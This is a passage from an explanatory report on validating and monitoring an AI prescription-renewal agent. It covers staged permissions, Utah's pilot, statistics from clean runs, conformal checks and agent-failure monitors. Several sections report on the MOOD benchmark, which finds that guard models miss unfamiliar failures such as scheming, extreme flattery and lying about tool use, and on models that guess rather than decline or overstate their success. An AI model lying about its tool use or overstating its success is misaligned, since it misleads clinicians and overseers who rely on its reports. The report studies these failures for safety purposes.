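But some mistakes can't show up at this stage. A dummy pharmacy link may accept an order that the real pharmacy would reject. If the agent would have asked a patient for a new blood-pressure reading, nobody learns whether the patient would have sent one. When a clinician refuses a renewal that the agent would have granted, nobody can observe how the tablets would have affected the patient.

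The next stage is the second of the clinic's four permission levels, where a clinician approves each action before the agent takes it. Approved orders go through the real tools, which tests the parts that silent running left out, and the clinician can still catch the agent's mistakes before they affect the patient.

When clinicians approve drafts, they see the agent's answer first, which weakens the check. After a hundred good drafts, a clinician can easily approve the next one without opening the patient's record. A high approval rate could then mean that the agent is good or that the checking is poor. The clinic can test the checking by mixing in drafts with planted errors, such as a doubled dose, and having the software block them from reaching the pharmacy. If clinicians catch 18 of 20 planted errors, their approvals are some evidence that the agent's drafts are sound. If they catch only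 ten, they are probably also missing about half of the agent's real errors of that kind.

In the last stage, the agent acts and a person reviews each case afterwards. A mistake can now reach a patient, so the review has to happen before the mistake does much harm. If the pharmacy hands over tablets within two hours, a review the next morning can't stop the first dose. The clinic could start with drugs for which one wrong dose is unlikely to be dangerous, or ask the pharmacy to hold the agent's orders until the afternoon.

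Before each stage, the clinic should decide how many cases it needs, which errors would stop the test, and who has the authority to move the agent to the next stage. If it chooses the number of cases after the stage has begun, it may be tempted to end the stage after a good week.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is trying an AI tool similar to the invented clinic's agent. The tool, run by the health technology company Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* that state and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the Food and Drug Administration signalled that it wouldn't intervene.

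The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes a three-phase rollout of an AI tool that can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed the drug. The tool can't issue new prescriptions, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. In Phase 1, a licensed practitioner must authorise every request before it goes to the pharmacy, so the pilot begins at the approval stage. Most measurements of benefit are planned for later phases.

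In the first five months, the tool reportedly recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28%, and physicians judged 69% of the escalations appropriate. For every 1,000 requests, physicians therefore disagreed with about 65 recommended renewals and thought about 87 escalations unnecessary. An unnecessary escalation takes some of a physician's time. The 65 renewals are the greater concern, because without the prior check they would have gone to the pharmacy.

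Disagreements between a reviewer and the tool vary in how much risk they pose. After about three months, the state office wrote that Doctronic had classed the reported disagreements as anything from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", and that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Licensed practitioners reviewed the renewals, but Doctronic supplied the analysis of their disagreements with its tool. The evidence would be stronger if independent clinicians judged the same cases without seeing the tool's answers. The lack of reported serious incidents is also weak evidence that the tool could act alone, because a practitioner had the chance to stop every bad renewal. A third-party report found potential weaknesses when testers deliberately tried to misuse the tool, though the state office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

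Critics objected that the tool didn't have full access to patients' medical records. Pharmacy dispensing records don't reliably include a recent kidney test or a new diagnosis. In a May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) accepted that this information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers, but replied that ordinary care often lacks it too. Utah pharmacists, for instance, can already give emergency refills from their own records. The office also noted that the pilot's list of about 190 common drugs excluded those that need routine laboratory monitoring. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, and still serve those who declined both.

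The comparison with ordinary care has limits, some of which the memorandum acknowledges. A pharmacist may know the patient and can talk to them face to face. The argument about the drug list is weaker still, because the list still contained drugs for which test results mattered. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns, the memorandum proposed requiring a blood test around the first refill of chlorthalidone, a drug for high blood pressure, and current laboratory results for three drugs that prevent blood clots. It also proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list. It was much better to find this out while practitioners were approving every renewal than to find it out later.

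The dispute continued after the proposals. In July 2026, Constantin reported in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (2026) that the board wanted the pilot halted. The article describes an AI renewing prescriptions "without a doctor". That doesn't match the state's account of Phase 1, which the pilot was still in at the state's three-month update. It would fit a later phase, when the tool no longer needs approval for each renewal.

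### What 250 clean cases can show

Accounts of the Utah pilot differ on whether physicians have to check the first 250 renewals in total or the first 250 in each class of drug. This difference matters a great deal, as we can see from a short calculation.

Suppose the agent makes a serious error in a proportion *p* of cases, independently from one case to the next. The chance of seeing no serious error in *n* cases is then $(1-p)^n$. The highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

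$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 250 cases, this gives about 1.2%.

| Cases with no serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Serious errors in 10,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 582 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 119 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |

The true rate may be much lower, but 250 requests without a serious error are too few to show this. Whether 1.2% would be acceptable depends on how much harm an error does, which is part of deciding how much the agent may do. A single serious error among the 250 would raise the limit to about 1.9%. Establishing a lower limit takes more requests. At 400 eligible requests a month, the clinic would reach 250 in under three weeks but would need seven and a half months to reach 3,000.

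The limit applies only to the mix of cases the clinicians checked. If Utah's 250 renewals are the total across all drugs, that is little more than one for each of the roughly 190 drugs on the list. Suppose one drug accounts for 2% of requests, and the agent makes serious errors in a quarter of those and in no others. Its overall rate of serious errors is 0.5%, and 250 checks would still have a 29% chance of finding none. Checking 250 renewals for each class of drug would almost certainly reveal a problem that affected a quarter of the renewals in one class.

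The calculation also assumes that the reviewers notice every serious error. If they catch only half of the errors planted to test them, the limit for 250 clean cases doubles to about 2.4%. Escalated requests shouldn't count towards the 250, because the agent never proposed to act on them. At Utah's rate of 72%, collecting 250 recommended renewals would take about 350 requests. If the supplier changes the model or its instructions after the 200th case, the clinic has to start counting again, because the first 200 cases came from a different agent.

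## Checking each case before the agent acts

The harness has to check each live request before the agent acts on it. The easiest check compares the request with the written conditions and looks for missing data. Measuring how far the request lies from the tested cases takes more work, because the clinic has to keep those cases in a usable form. A conformal test takes the most work, since it needs extra tested cases that weren't used to build the distance measure, but it limits how often the clinic will flag an ordinary request by mistake. All of these checks are based on the agent's inputs rather than its own confidence.

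### Written conditions and missing data

Code can compare a patient's age with the limits in the applicability statement almost instantly. *Making AI Algorithms Safer*, by the developers of the sepsis prediction model COMPOSER, explains why a written label needs a check like this to enforce it. A label may state that an appliance needs a 100-volt supply, but only a circuit breaker will cut the power when someone plugs the appliance into a 220-volt socket.

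Missing data need their own check because a prediction model will often return a number even when inputs are missing. Many systems fill a gap with the patient's last known value or the average for all patients. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) warn in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* that a patient with few measurements may get a low risk score, which could falsely reassure staff. If the clinic's harness replaced a missing kidney test with the average result, the risk model would score the patient as if their kidneys were healthy. The harness should therefore check for missing values before any other software fills them in.

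### Distance from the tested cases

Written ranges miss unusual combinations of values. A common way to find them is the Mahalanobis distance, a close relative of the leverage that chemists use:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

Here *x* holds the new patient's inputs and *μ* holds the average of each input across the tested patients. The matrix *Σ* records how much each input varies and which inputs vary together.

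Suppose the clinic's tested patients have an average age of 60 and an average kidney filtration rate of 80, with standard deviations of 8 and 16. Older patients tend to have weaker kidneys, with a correlation of −0.6 between age and filtration rate. Two patients, aged 74 and 46, both have a filtration rate of 52 and meet the clinic's written conditions. The 74-year-old is at a distance of 2.0 from the average patient, and the 46-year-old is at 3.9. Both ages are 14 years from the average, but a filtration rate this low is much less common in younger patients.

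If the younger patient's kidney result were missing and the harness filled in the average, the distance would fall from 3.9 to 2.2. Filling a gap can make a patient look more ordinary, so the check for missing data has to come first.

The Mahalanobis distance works best when the tested cases form a single, roughly oval cloud. An autoencoder can handle more complicated patterns. It is a neural network that compresses a patient's data and then reconstructs them. If it is trained only on the original patients, it usually does badly at reconstructing data from patients unlike them, so the reconstruction error can serve as a distance.

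Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, used an autoencoder to test whether a model does worse on unfamiliar patients. They studied 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals who had a heart valve replaced through a catheter. They trained a model on four of the hospitals to predict death within 30 days, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this with each hospital held out in turn. In every test, prediction error rose as patients became less familiar. At one hospital, it rose gradually across most patients and then jumped in the least familiar tenth.

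This is useful evidence for setting permissions, because unfamiliar patients are a problem for the clinic only if the agent does worse on them. But the study measured error with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a death, 0 for a survival). This score rises when deaths are more common, even if every predicted risk is correct. A model that correctly gives every patient a 3% risk scores 0.029, and the score is 0.09 if the correct risk is 10%. If the unfamiliar patients were also sicker, some of the rise in error came from the extra deaths rather than worse predictions.

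The distance score also has no natural cutoff between similar and dissimilar patients. The Dutch study set its cutoff at the 90th percentile, and a clinic would have to choose its own. An autoencoder does have a practical advantage, because a supplier could send the clinic a trained one and the clinic could measure distances without seeing the original patients' records.

Distance measures can find very different patients but are poor at finding slightly different ones. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) compared 24 detection methods on tens of thousands of intensive-care patients. It scored each method by AUC, the chance that the method rates an unfamiliar patient as stranger than a familiar one. When the unfamiliar patients came from a different database, an autoencoder scored 0.97 on one database and 0.998 on the other. In another test, the methods learned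 from patients over 70 and had to pick out younger patients in the same database. The autoencoder scored 0.50 and 0.57, and every other method was also close to guessing.

A one-line check of the date of birth would have separated those two age groups perfectly. So the clinic needs its written age limit for the 82-year-old woman, however sophisticated its distance measure is.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found a further problem with distances that use a prediction model's internal features. They trained an image network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then used the Mahalanobis distance between its features to detect pictures of dogs. The AUC was 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. The network hadn't been trained to tell dogs from cats, so it gave them similar features. Larger models and more data didn't remove the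 problem. At the clinic, a risk model that ignores pregnancy would treat a pregnant woman of 42 as an ordinary patient, although some blood-pressure drugs can harm a fetus. It would be safer to calculate the distance from the patient's record, including fields the risk model doesn't use.

### A conformal test

A conformal test replaces an arbitrary cut-off with a comparison. The clinic sets aside *n* reference cases from its validation and calculates how strange each one is, using any distance measure that it built without them. It then does the same for the new case and calculates a p-value:

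$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of reference cases at least as strange as the new case}}{n + 1}$$

If 5 of the 199 reference cases are at least as strange as the new request, then *p* = (1 + 5)/200 = 0.03. If the clinic rejects requests with a p-value of 0.05 or less, it rejects this one.

If the new request comes from the same source as the reference cases, it is equally likely to take any place when all 200 are ranked by strangeness. The test rejects it only if it is among the ten strangest, so the chance of rejection is 10/200, or 5%. The 1 added in the formula counts the new case itself. It also means that small reference sets can't support a strict test. With only 18 reference cases, the lowest possible p-value is 1/19, or about 0.053, so the test could never reject anything at 0.05.

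This argument assumes that the new case and the reference cases are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The clinic could break this assumption by keeping only tidy records as reference cases or by taking them all from one winter. Including several requests from each of a few regular patients could also break it, because a request from a new patient would then differ from the rest.

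If the assumption holds, the test will wrongly flag at most 5% of ordinary requests on average. This guarantee doesn't cover how many requests outside the validated conditions the test will catch. If a clinic used a random number as its measure of strangeness, the guarantee would still hold, but the test would catch only 5% of the requests outside those conditions. A p-value of 0.03 also doesn't mean that there is a 3% chance that the request is ordinary.

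The 5% is also an average over all the reference sets the clinic might have drawn. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that this average gives little assurance to someone who has only one set, which may be unrepresentative. For 95 in 100 sets of 199 reference cases, the clinic's actual rate of false flags would be between 2.4% and 8.4%. With 1,999 cases, the range narrows to between 4.1% and 6.0%. Bates and colleagues offer a stricter p-value that holds for a particular reference set with a chosen level of confidence, though it can catch fewer strange cases.

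They also show that combining many p-values can cause too many false alarms when the p-values share one reference set. Suppose the clinic used Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, to test whether a whole batch of requests was ordinary. With three times as many new requests as reference cases, a test meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time would give one about 20% of the time.

### A sepsis model with a built-in check

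COMPOSER is the nearest clinical precedent for checking each case this way. Every hour, it uses 40 clinical variables to estimate whether a patient will develop sepsis in the next 4 to 48 hours. It has three modules.

Its first module reduces the influence of old measurements. It multiplies each value by a weight that depends on *δ*, the number of hours since the measurement:

$$w(\delta) = 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha^2 \delta/24}}\right)$$

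The model learns a separate *α* for each variable to control how quickly a measurement loses weight. A new measurement has a weight of 1. If *α* is 1, the weight falls to 0.54 after a day and 0.09 after three days. Because the values are scaled so that their average is zero, an old result gradually fades towards the average. A small network then compresses all the inputs into a shorter list of numbers.

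The second module, the conformal test, compares the compressed data with two reference sets, one from patients who were developing sepsis and one from patients who weren't. If the p-value is above 0.05 for either set, the case goes on to the third module, which calculates the risk of sepsis. Otherwise COMPOSER labels the case "indeterminate" and gives no prediction.

The test's formula leaves out the standard method's added 1, which makes little difference with a large reference set. More importantly, Shashikumar and colleagues selected the reference cases rather than drawing them at random. They searched for the limits on missing data and prediction error that gave the best results, and kept the cases within those limits. Ordinary new cases aren't exchangeable with this selected group, so the 0.05 threshold doesn't guarantee a 5% rate of false flags. The test is better understood as a filter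 for cases that resemble those the model handled well. That may suit an agent's permissions even better, but the clinic would have to measure the filter's error rates itself.

Shashikumar and colleagues evaluated COMPOSER on 515,720 patients in six groups, from intensive care units and emergency departments in San Diego and at Emory. The test accepted 75% to 86% of the hourly prediction windows. It rejected windows before sepsis about half as often as other windows, because the developers chose the reference sets to produce this difference. Typically, about 1% of patients with sepsis had every relevant window rejected.

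In Emory's intensive care units, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient per hour, compared with 0.296 for a simpler neural network with the same number of inputs. In a unit with 20 beds, that would be about 21 false alarms a day instead of 142. In the emergency department, the rates were 0.038 for COMPOSER and 0.172 for the simpler network.

It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from the conformal test, because the simpler network also lacked COMPOSER's way of handling old measurements. In Emory's intensive care units, the share of alarms that were correct barely rose, from 23.0% to 24.3%. With so many fewer false alarms, it should have risen much more, unless COMPOSER also gave far fewer correct alarms or the study counted alarms differently for the two measures. Compared with Epic's sepsis model in San Diego, COMPOSER gave far fewer false alarms in intensive care (0.029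 against 0.132) but only slightly fewer in the emergency department (0.047 against 0.05).

Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it is "not readily obvious" how staff should treat indeterminate cases differently from low-risk ones. They suggest sorting the indeterminate cases by risk score and amount of missing data, so that staff might order more blood tests for some. They also suggest a hospital could use the weekly or monthly rate of rejected cases as a signal to update the model.

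COMPOSER later went into use in two San Diego emergency departments, after a silent trial in which physicians reviewed its output. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compares 5,065 patients with sepsis before the launch with 1,152 in the five months after it. In the later group, 9.5% died in hospital. A statistical model of earlier trends had predicted 11.4% (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%), which would have meant about 22 more deaths.

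The study wasn't randomised, no department went without COMPOSER over the same months, and only one of the two hospitals had a significant fall in deaths. It tested the whole system of alerts to nurses and reported no separate results for indeterminate cases, so it doesn't show whether rejecting unfamiliar patients helped. Nurses saw an alert only when the risk score passed a threshold, and if COMPOSER gave no score, they could carry on with usual care. But the clinic's agent has a patient waiting for tablets, so somebody has to decide in advance what happens to a rejected request, and the safest default is to escalate it.

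### Where a conformal guarantee stops

Conformal methods can also put a range around a prediction, built to contain the true outcome in, say, 95% of cases. The 95% figure, too, holds only on average. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. If 4% of patients were under 25, the ranges could be wrong for all of them and still be right 95% of the time overall, as long as they were right for 99% of the other patients.

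Patients would prefer a guarantee that holds for each of them. Without assumptions about the data, a method can give one only by making its ranges uselessly wide, because outcomes might change abruptly at exactly one patient's combination of values. If no earlier patient had that combination, the data can't rule out such a change.

A weaker promise would be 95% accuracy within every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. Making the ranges wide enough to be right for 99.5% of all patients would achieve this. Even if all the errors fell within one tenth of the patients, they would affect only 5% of that group. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better than this crude one, but they found a workable method for a limited family of groups, such as patients similar to the one in question.

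The test for strange inputs has the same weakness. If 5% of the clinic's patients were over 70, the test could flag half of them and 2.6% of everyone else, and the overall rate would still be 5%. The clinic could keep a separate reference set for each group it was worried about, but this would require many more tested cases.

A conformal guarantee also requires new patients to be exchangeable with the reference patients. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) built five models of chronic kidney disease from the records of 400 patients at a hospital in India. The conformal method was supposed to include the right diagnosis in its answer for 90% of patients. It did so for 80% to 98% of held-back patients from the same hospital, but only 21% to 25% of 97 patients in Boston.

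This is weak evidence about how far coverage would fall in practice. The Boston patients came from a 100-patient demonstration set released for workshops and software development. Only 23 of them (24%) had kidney disease, compared with 62.5% in the Indian data. Seven of the models' 24 inputs were missing, so Eniolade filled them with typical values from India. The Indian data were also unrealistically easy, since all five models ranked the held-back patients perfectly.

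One model gave a single diagnosis for each of the 97 patients and was right for 23.7% of them. The same share had kidney disease, so diagnosing it in everyone would have given the same accuracy. Eniolade presents the exercise as a stress test, not an estimate of clinical performance, but it shows that a model can give definite answers when its inputs are unusable. A simple check for missing data would have stopped all 97 cases.

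A much larger study had a better result. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor to Predict Sepsis Mortality*, built a model at one Boston hospital and tested it on 10,362 patients from other American hospitals. They aimed for an error rate of 10% and got 10.5% at the original hospital and 11.8% at the others. The method kept errors near the target partly by flagging more predictions for a clinician, 38.6% at the other hospitals compared with 29.4% at the original one.

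But these error rates count every flagged patient as a case without an error. Among patients the model didn't flag, about 15% of predictions were wrong at the original hospital and 19% elsewhere. An agent would act on those predictions, so a deployer should ask for the error rate among unflagged cases.

Stricter settings reduce such errors but create more work. Abdulai, Storm and Ehrlich (2025), in *I don't know*, tested a model that predicts where emergency patients will go after triage. It returned "Don't know" for 4.9% of patients at a confidence setting of 60%, and for 34.5% at a setting of 90%. The share of positive cases it identified rose from 74% to 88%. At those rates, a clinic with 400 requests a month would pass 138 of them to clinicians instead of 20.

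Neither the distance measure nor the conformal test detects a pure concept shift, in which familiar-looking requests need new answers. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that even someone with complete knowledge of the original data can't determine a model's accuracy on new cases from their inputs without assuming something about the kind of change that took place. At the clinic, the written condition on the guideline edition would catch a change of guideline if someone had updated the register.

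### Unfamiliar text

The clinic's agent also reads patients' messages, and unfamiliar text is harder to define. Language models learn from vast collections of text that outsiders usually can't inspect, so a deployer rarely knows whether the training data included anything similar to a given message. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by training a small model from scratch on simple stories without spelling mistakes, so that any misspelling is new to it, but this isn't possible with a commercial model.

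A deployer can instead compare new text with the cases it tested. Messages in Swahili may be common in a model's training data, but they are outside the clinic's validated conditions if every tested message was in English. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the task rule, the tool interface or the safety policy can also change, even when the text does not. Checking the harness's configuration would detect a new tool more reliably than any analysis of the patient's message.

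*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) measures how well software can spot unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour by a language model. Its benchmark, MOOD, tests guard models, which assess whether a conversation is safe. So that the failures would be new to the guard models, Feng and colleagues trained their own on safety data that left out seven kinds of failure, including scheming, extreme flattery and lying about the use of tools. The underlying language models' original training may have included such behaviour, but the safety data didn't train them to treat it as unsafe.

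The researchers then added detectors for unfamiliar text. One used perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the words are to a language model. Another used the Mahalanobis distance between the guard model's internal features. They set each combination to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations. As a further test, they translated harmless conversations into Swahili. These are the results for a guard model with nine billion parameters:

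| Monitor | Unfamiliar failures caught, on average | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 38.8% | 0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With both | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The detectors helped, but more than half of the failures still went undetected, and the gains varied widely by type of failure. Adding both detectors raised the detection rate for successful jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) from 46% to 70%. For conversations in which the assistant lied about missing or failed tools, the rate rose only from 0.6% to 0.7%. Perplexity is averaged over the whole conversation, so a single false statement about a tool has little effect on it. This is a serious weakness when monitoring agents, because agents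 use tools constantly.

The Swahili results show that a low rate of false alarms on familiar cases is a poor guide to the rate on harmless but unfamiliar ones. Adding twenty examples removed most of these false alarms without reducing the share of failures caught. At the clinic, however, adding Swahili messages to the reference data would stop the flags whether or not the agent understood Swahili well. The clinic should add them only after measuring how well the agent handles such requests.

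A check before the agent starts will also miss problems that appear only once it is working. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents recognise when they shouldn't act. In 97 of its 263 pairs of tasks (37%), the reason not to act appears only once the agent uses its tools, for instance when a tool fails or two sources conflict. In the other 166, it is detectable before the agent starts. This split was a design choice, so the share in real work could be quite different.

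### How many flags are right

Even a good check will give mostly false flags if few requests are outside the validated conditions. Suppose the clinic receives 10,000 requests, 2% of which are outside. Its check catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It flags 160 of the 200 requests that are outside and 490 of the 9,800 that aren't. About one in four of the 650 flags is right, and the check misses 40 requests that are outside.

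The result depends heavily on how common such requests are, as the table shows for the same check:

| Requests outside the conditions | Flags | Correct flags | Share of flags that are correct | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 538 | 40 | 7% | 10 |
| 2% | 650 | 160 | 25% | 40 |
| 10% | 1,250 | 800 | 64% | 200 |

If a neighbouring practice closed and its patients signed up, the clinic might move from the second row to the third. A much larger share of the flags would be right, but missed requests would rise from 40 to 200.

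The check is still useful when 2% of requests are outside the conditions. Only 0.4% of the 9,350 requests that it doesn't flag are outside them. If a clinician needed three minutes for each flag, reviewing the flags would take about 33 hours per 10,000 requests. After seeing three false flags for every correct one, clinicians may start to approve flagged requests without looking closely. Telling them the reason for each flag, such as "kidney result missing" or "unusual combination of age and kidney function", would give them something specific to check.

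The assumed 80% catch rate is optimistic for patients who differ only slightly from the tested ones. A detector that did no better than guessing, as in the intensive-care test with different age groups, would catch only 10 of the 200 requests and still produce 500 flags. The clinic can test its own check by switching off the written age limit and running the check on past requests known to fall outside the conditions, such as those from patients over 75. It should also try requests that differ in less obvious ways, because the written conditions already catch the obvious ones.

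## Watching for failure during a task of many steps

A request can pass every check at the start and still go wrong, because the agent's own actions determine what it reads next. The harness therefore has to keep checking while the agent works. Suppose the man of 60 with steady readings asks for his tablets, and his record meets all the clinic's conditions. The agent searches for his latest kidney test but opens the record of another patient with the same name. From then on, it is using information about someone the harness never checked.

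### How errors add up

Ten independent steps at 99% reliability had about a 90% chance of all going right. With 50 steps, the chance is much lower:

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$$

To complete 99% of these longer tasks without an error, an agent would need to get about 99.98% of steps right.

Real errors aren't independent and often cluster in difficult cases. Suppose the agent gets 10% of steps wrong for the tenth of patients whose records are confusing, and none wrong for the rest. It still gets 99% of steps right, but it completes about 90% of 50-step tasks instead of 61%. Agents can also correct themselves. If errors were independent but the agent caught and fixed half of them, the completion rate would rise from 61% to about 78%.

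Assuming independence also ignores how an error affects later steps. A deployer usually measures the 99% figure on steps that start from correct information. After the agent opens the wrong record, that figure no longer applies, and one error can lead to several wrong actions.

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested how one early error affects an agent's final answer. Seven models did simulated calendar, weather and medical tasks, once normally and once with a wrong but valid value, such as another patient's number, planted in their first tool call. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the planted error raised the share of wrong final answers from 52.4% to 74.5%. Some models rarely completed a tool call, so the error could hardly affect them. In the 376 pairs where every tool call in the altered run went through, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%.

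The agents rarely noticed the odd result and retried with a correct call. They were older models, and their harness didn't give them the format the tools required, so newer agents may recover more often.

### Tool errors and ungrounded numbers

The warning signs that take the least compute to check are already in the agent's log. Gurram tested a monitor that stopped a run after its second tool error, or if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. It took about seven microseconds per run. On 600 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the monitor declined to answer 33.5%, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%.

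Most of that fall came from answering less often. A declined task can't have a wrong answer, so declining a third of the tasks at random would have cut the share to 37.1%. Choosing which tasks to decline accounted for only about 4 of the 23 percentage points.

Even that small advantage depended on how Gurram scored the answers. The original method accepted an answer if it shared certain words with a description of the task. A stricter method, usable for 475 of the tasks, checked the tool calls and the values in the answer. The table compares the monitored run with a control run of the same tasks.

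| | Word matching, 600 tasks | Stricter check, 475 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the control run | 335 | 331 |
| Tasks the monitor declined | 201 | 186 |
| Declined tasks that the control run got wrong | 133 | 100 |
| Number expected from declining at random | 112 | 130 |
| Wrong answers in the monitored run | 197 | 248 |

Under the stricter check, the monitor's choices were worse than chance, yet wrong answers still fell from 331 to 248 because the agent gave 186 fewer answers. Correct answers fell further, from 144 to 41. Of the answers the agent gave, 86% were wrong, compared with 70% in the control run. Some of the difference was chance, since two identical runs of the model disagree on about 15% of the labels. But a deployer who looked only at the number of wrong answers would have thought the monitor worked well.

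The tool-error rule also identified failures much more accurately than the number rule. With word matching, the control run had got wrong 85% of the tasks declined for tool errors, but only 24% of those declined for an ungrounded number. The number rule often flagged list numbering and parts of dates as invented figures. When the harness gave the model the format the tools expected, most tool errors disappeared, so the tool-error rule had little left to catch.

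Neither kind of warning reliably catches a wrong patient number, because the tool call succeeds and returns real data. The clinic's harness could instead compare the patient number in every tool call with the one on the request.

Checks written for a particular task can do much better. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) used the tool results to recalculate each total the agent reported, and checked whether it had made every required call. On 120 new runs, these checks caught 93% of failures and raised no false alarms in 64 successful runs. With only 64 successful runs, a false alarm rate of up to 4.6% is still plausible.

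The clinic could require the agent to open the latest kidney test, the latest blood pressure reading and the signed prescription before it drafts an order. Code could then check that the dose in the order matches the prescription. These checks wouldn't help if the laboratory sent a wrong but believable result, because the agent would copy it faithfully.

Dubey also tried to repair the failures. The software returned each flagged run to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts and let the agent continue from there. Retrying alone fixed 16% of 55 failed runs. Telling the model which check had failed fixed 45%, which raised the success rate across all 120 tasks in that test from 52% to 73%. The clinic could use the same method only until the order reaches the pharmacy.

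### Monitors that learn normal behaviour

A statistical monitor needs no list of possible mistakes. It learns what successful runs look like and raises an alarm when a new run looks different. Dubey's main monitor predicts features of the agent's next step, such as its wording, its choice of tool and how long it takes. It then keeps a running total of how far the predictions miss:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - \kappa)$$

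Here $z_t$ is how surprising step *t* was compared with successful runs, and *κ* is an allowance for ordinary variation. Suppose *κ* is 0.5 and the alarm sounds when the total passes 4. If $z_t$ is 1 at every step, the total grows by 0.5 a step and passes 4 at the ninth step, even though no single step would have set off the alarm.

The method therefore needs time to detect a failure. When a run continued for at least nine steps after the failure began, Dubey's monitor caught 40 percentage points more failures than a simpler one that didn't accumulate evidence. When it continued for three steps or fewer, the advantage was only nine points. An agent that renews prescriptions in 15 steps may send the order before enough evidence accumulates.

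Dubey first planted failures in live runs. Across different sets of runs, the monitor caught 48% to 100% of cases in which the agent got stuck in a loop and 17% to 100% of cases with a series of tool errors. The monitor caught at most 20% of cases in which the agent received the wrong document, because the agent kept behaving normally despite the bad information. Adding features that compared tool results with the agent's queries roughly doubled the detection of corrupted content.

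The monitor did much worse on failures that arose naturally. Thirty runs with a high randomness setting produced 11 failures. In seven, the agent stopped without giving an answer, in three it invented a count, and in one it mixed in unsupported information. The monitor caught one of the three invented counts. It also raised false alarms on 36% of successful runs, even after Dubey set its threshold using runs with the same randomness setting. A five-line check for a missing final answer caught all seven runs that ended without one. Eleven failures are too few for a precise detection rate, but they show why a deployer shouldn't test a monitor on planted failures alone.

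The monitor also needed retraining for each deployment. When Dubey trained it on one small open model, Qwen 2.5, and used it on another, Llama 3.1, with the same tasks and tools, its AUC was 0.527, close to chance, and it raised false alarms on 75% of successful runs. Training it on successful Llama runs raised the AUC to 0.885. Different models word their steps differently and are confident in different places, so a monitor trained on one model flags another's ordinary runs as abnormal.

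If the supplier updates the clinic's model, the clinic has to retrain and test its monitor as well as the agent. It could collect the new runs during silent running.

Another approach is to train the monitor on failures as well as successes. In *Dream2Discern*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict from a partly finished run whether it would fail. The model achieved over 90% weighted accuracy on two benchmarks. But the method needs many runs with known outcomes, and a clinic may have thousands of old runs without knowing which were right. Someone also has to choose the score at which the monitor raises an alarm.

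### The agent's own confidence

Asking the agent how sure it is would be simpler, but this works only if the agent is less confident when it is wrong, and models differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a test of 3,000 open-ended questions described in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, the "hallucination rate" is the share it answered wrongly instead of declining. The firm scores accuracy separately, since a model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero.

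Models differ in how often they guess when they lack an answer, and a newer version can guess more than the one it replaces. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra guessed in 51% of such cases, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, it reported 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. The rate for Google's Gemini 4 Argon was 4% in October. These tests use factual questions, though, and a model that declines an obscure question may still be wrongly confident that it has finished a task.

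In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had each model attempt 100 difficult programming tasks, then asked the same model to review the finished work and estimate the chance that it had succeeded.

| Model | Average estimate after the task | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
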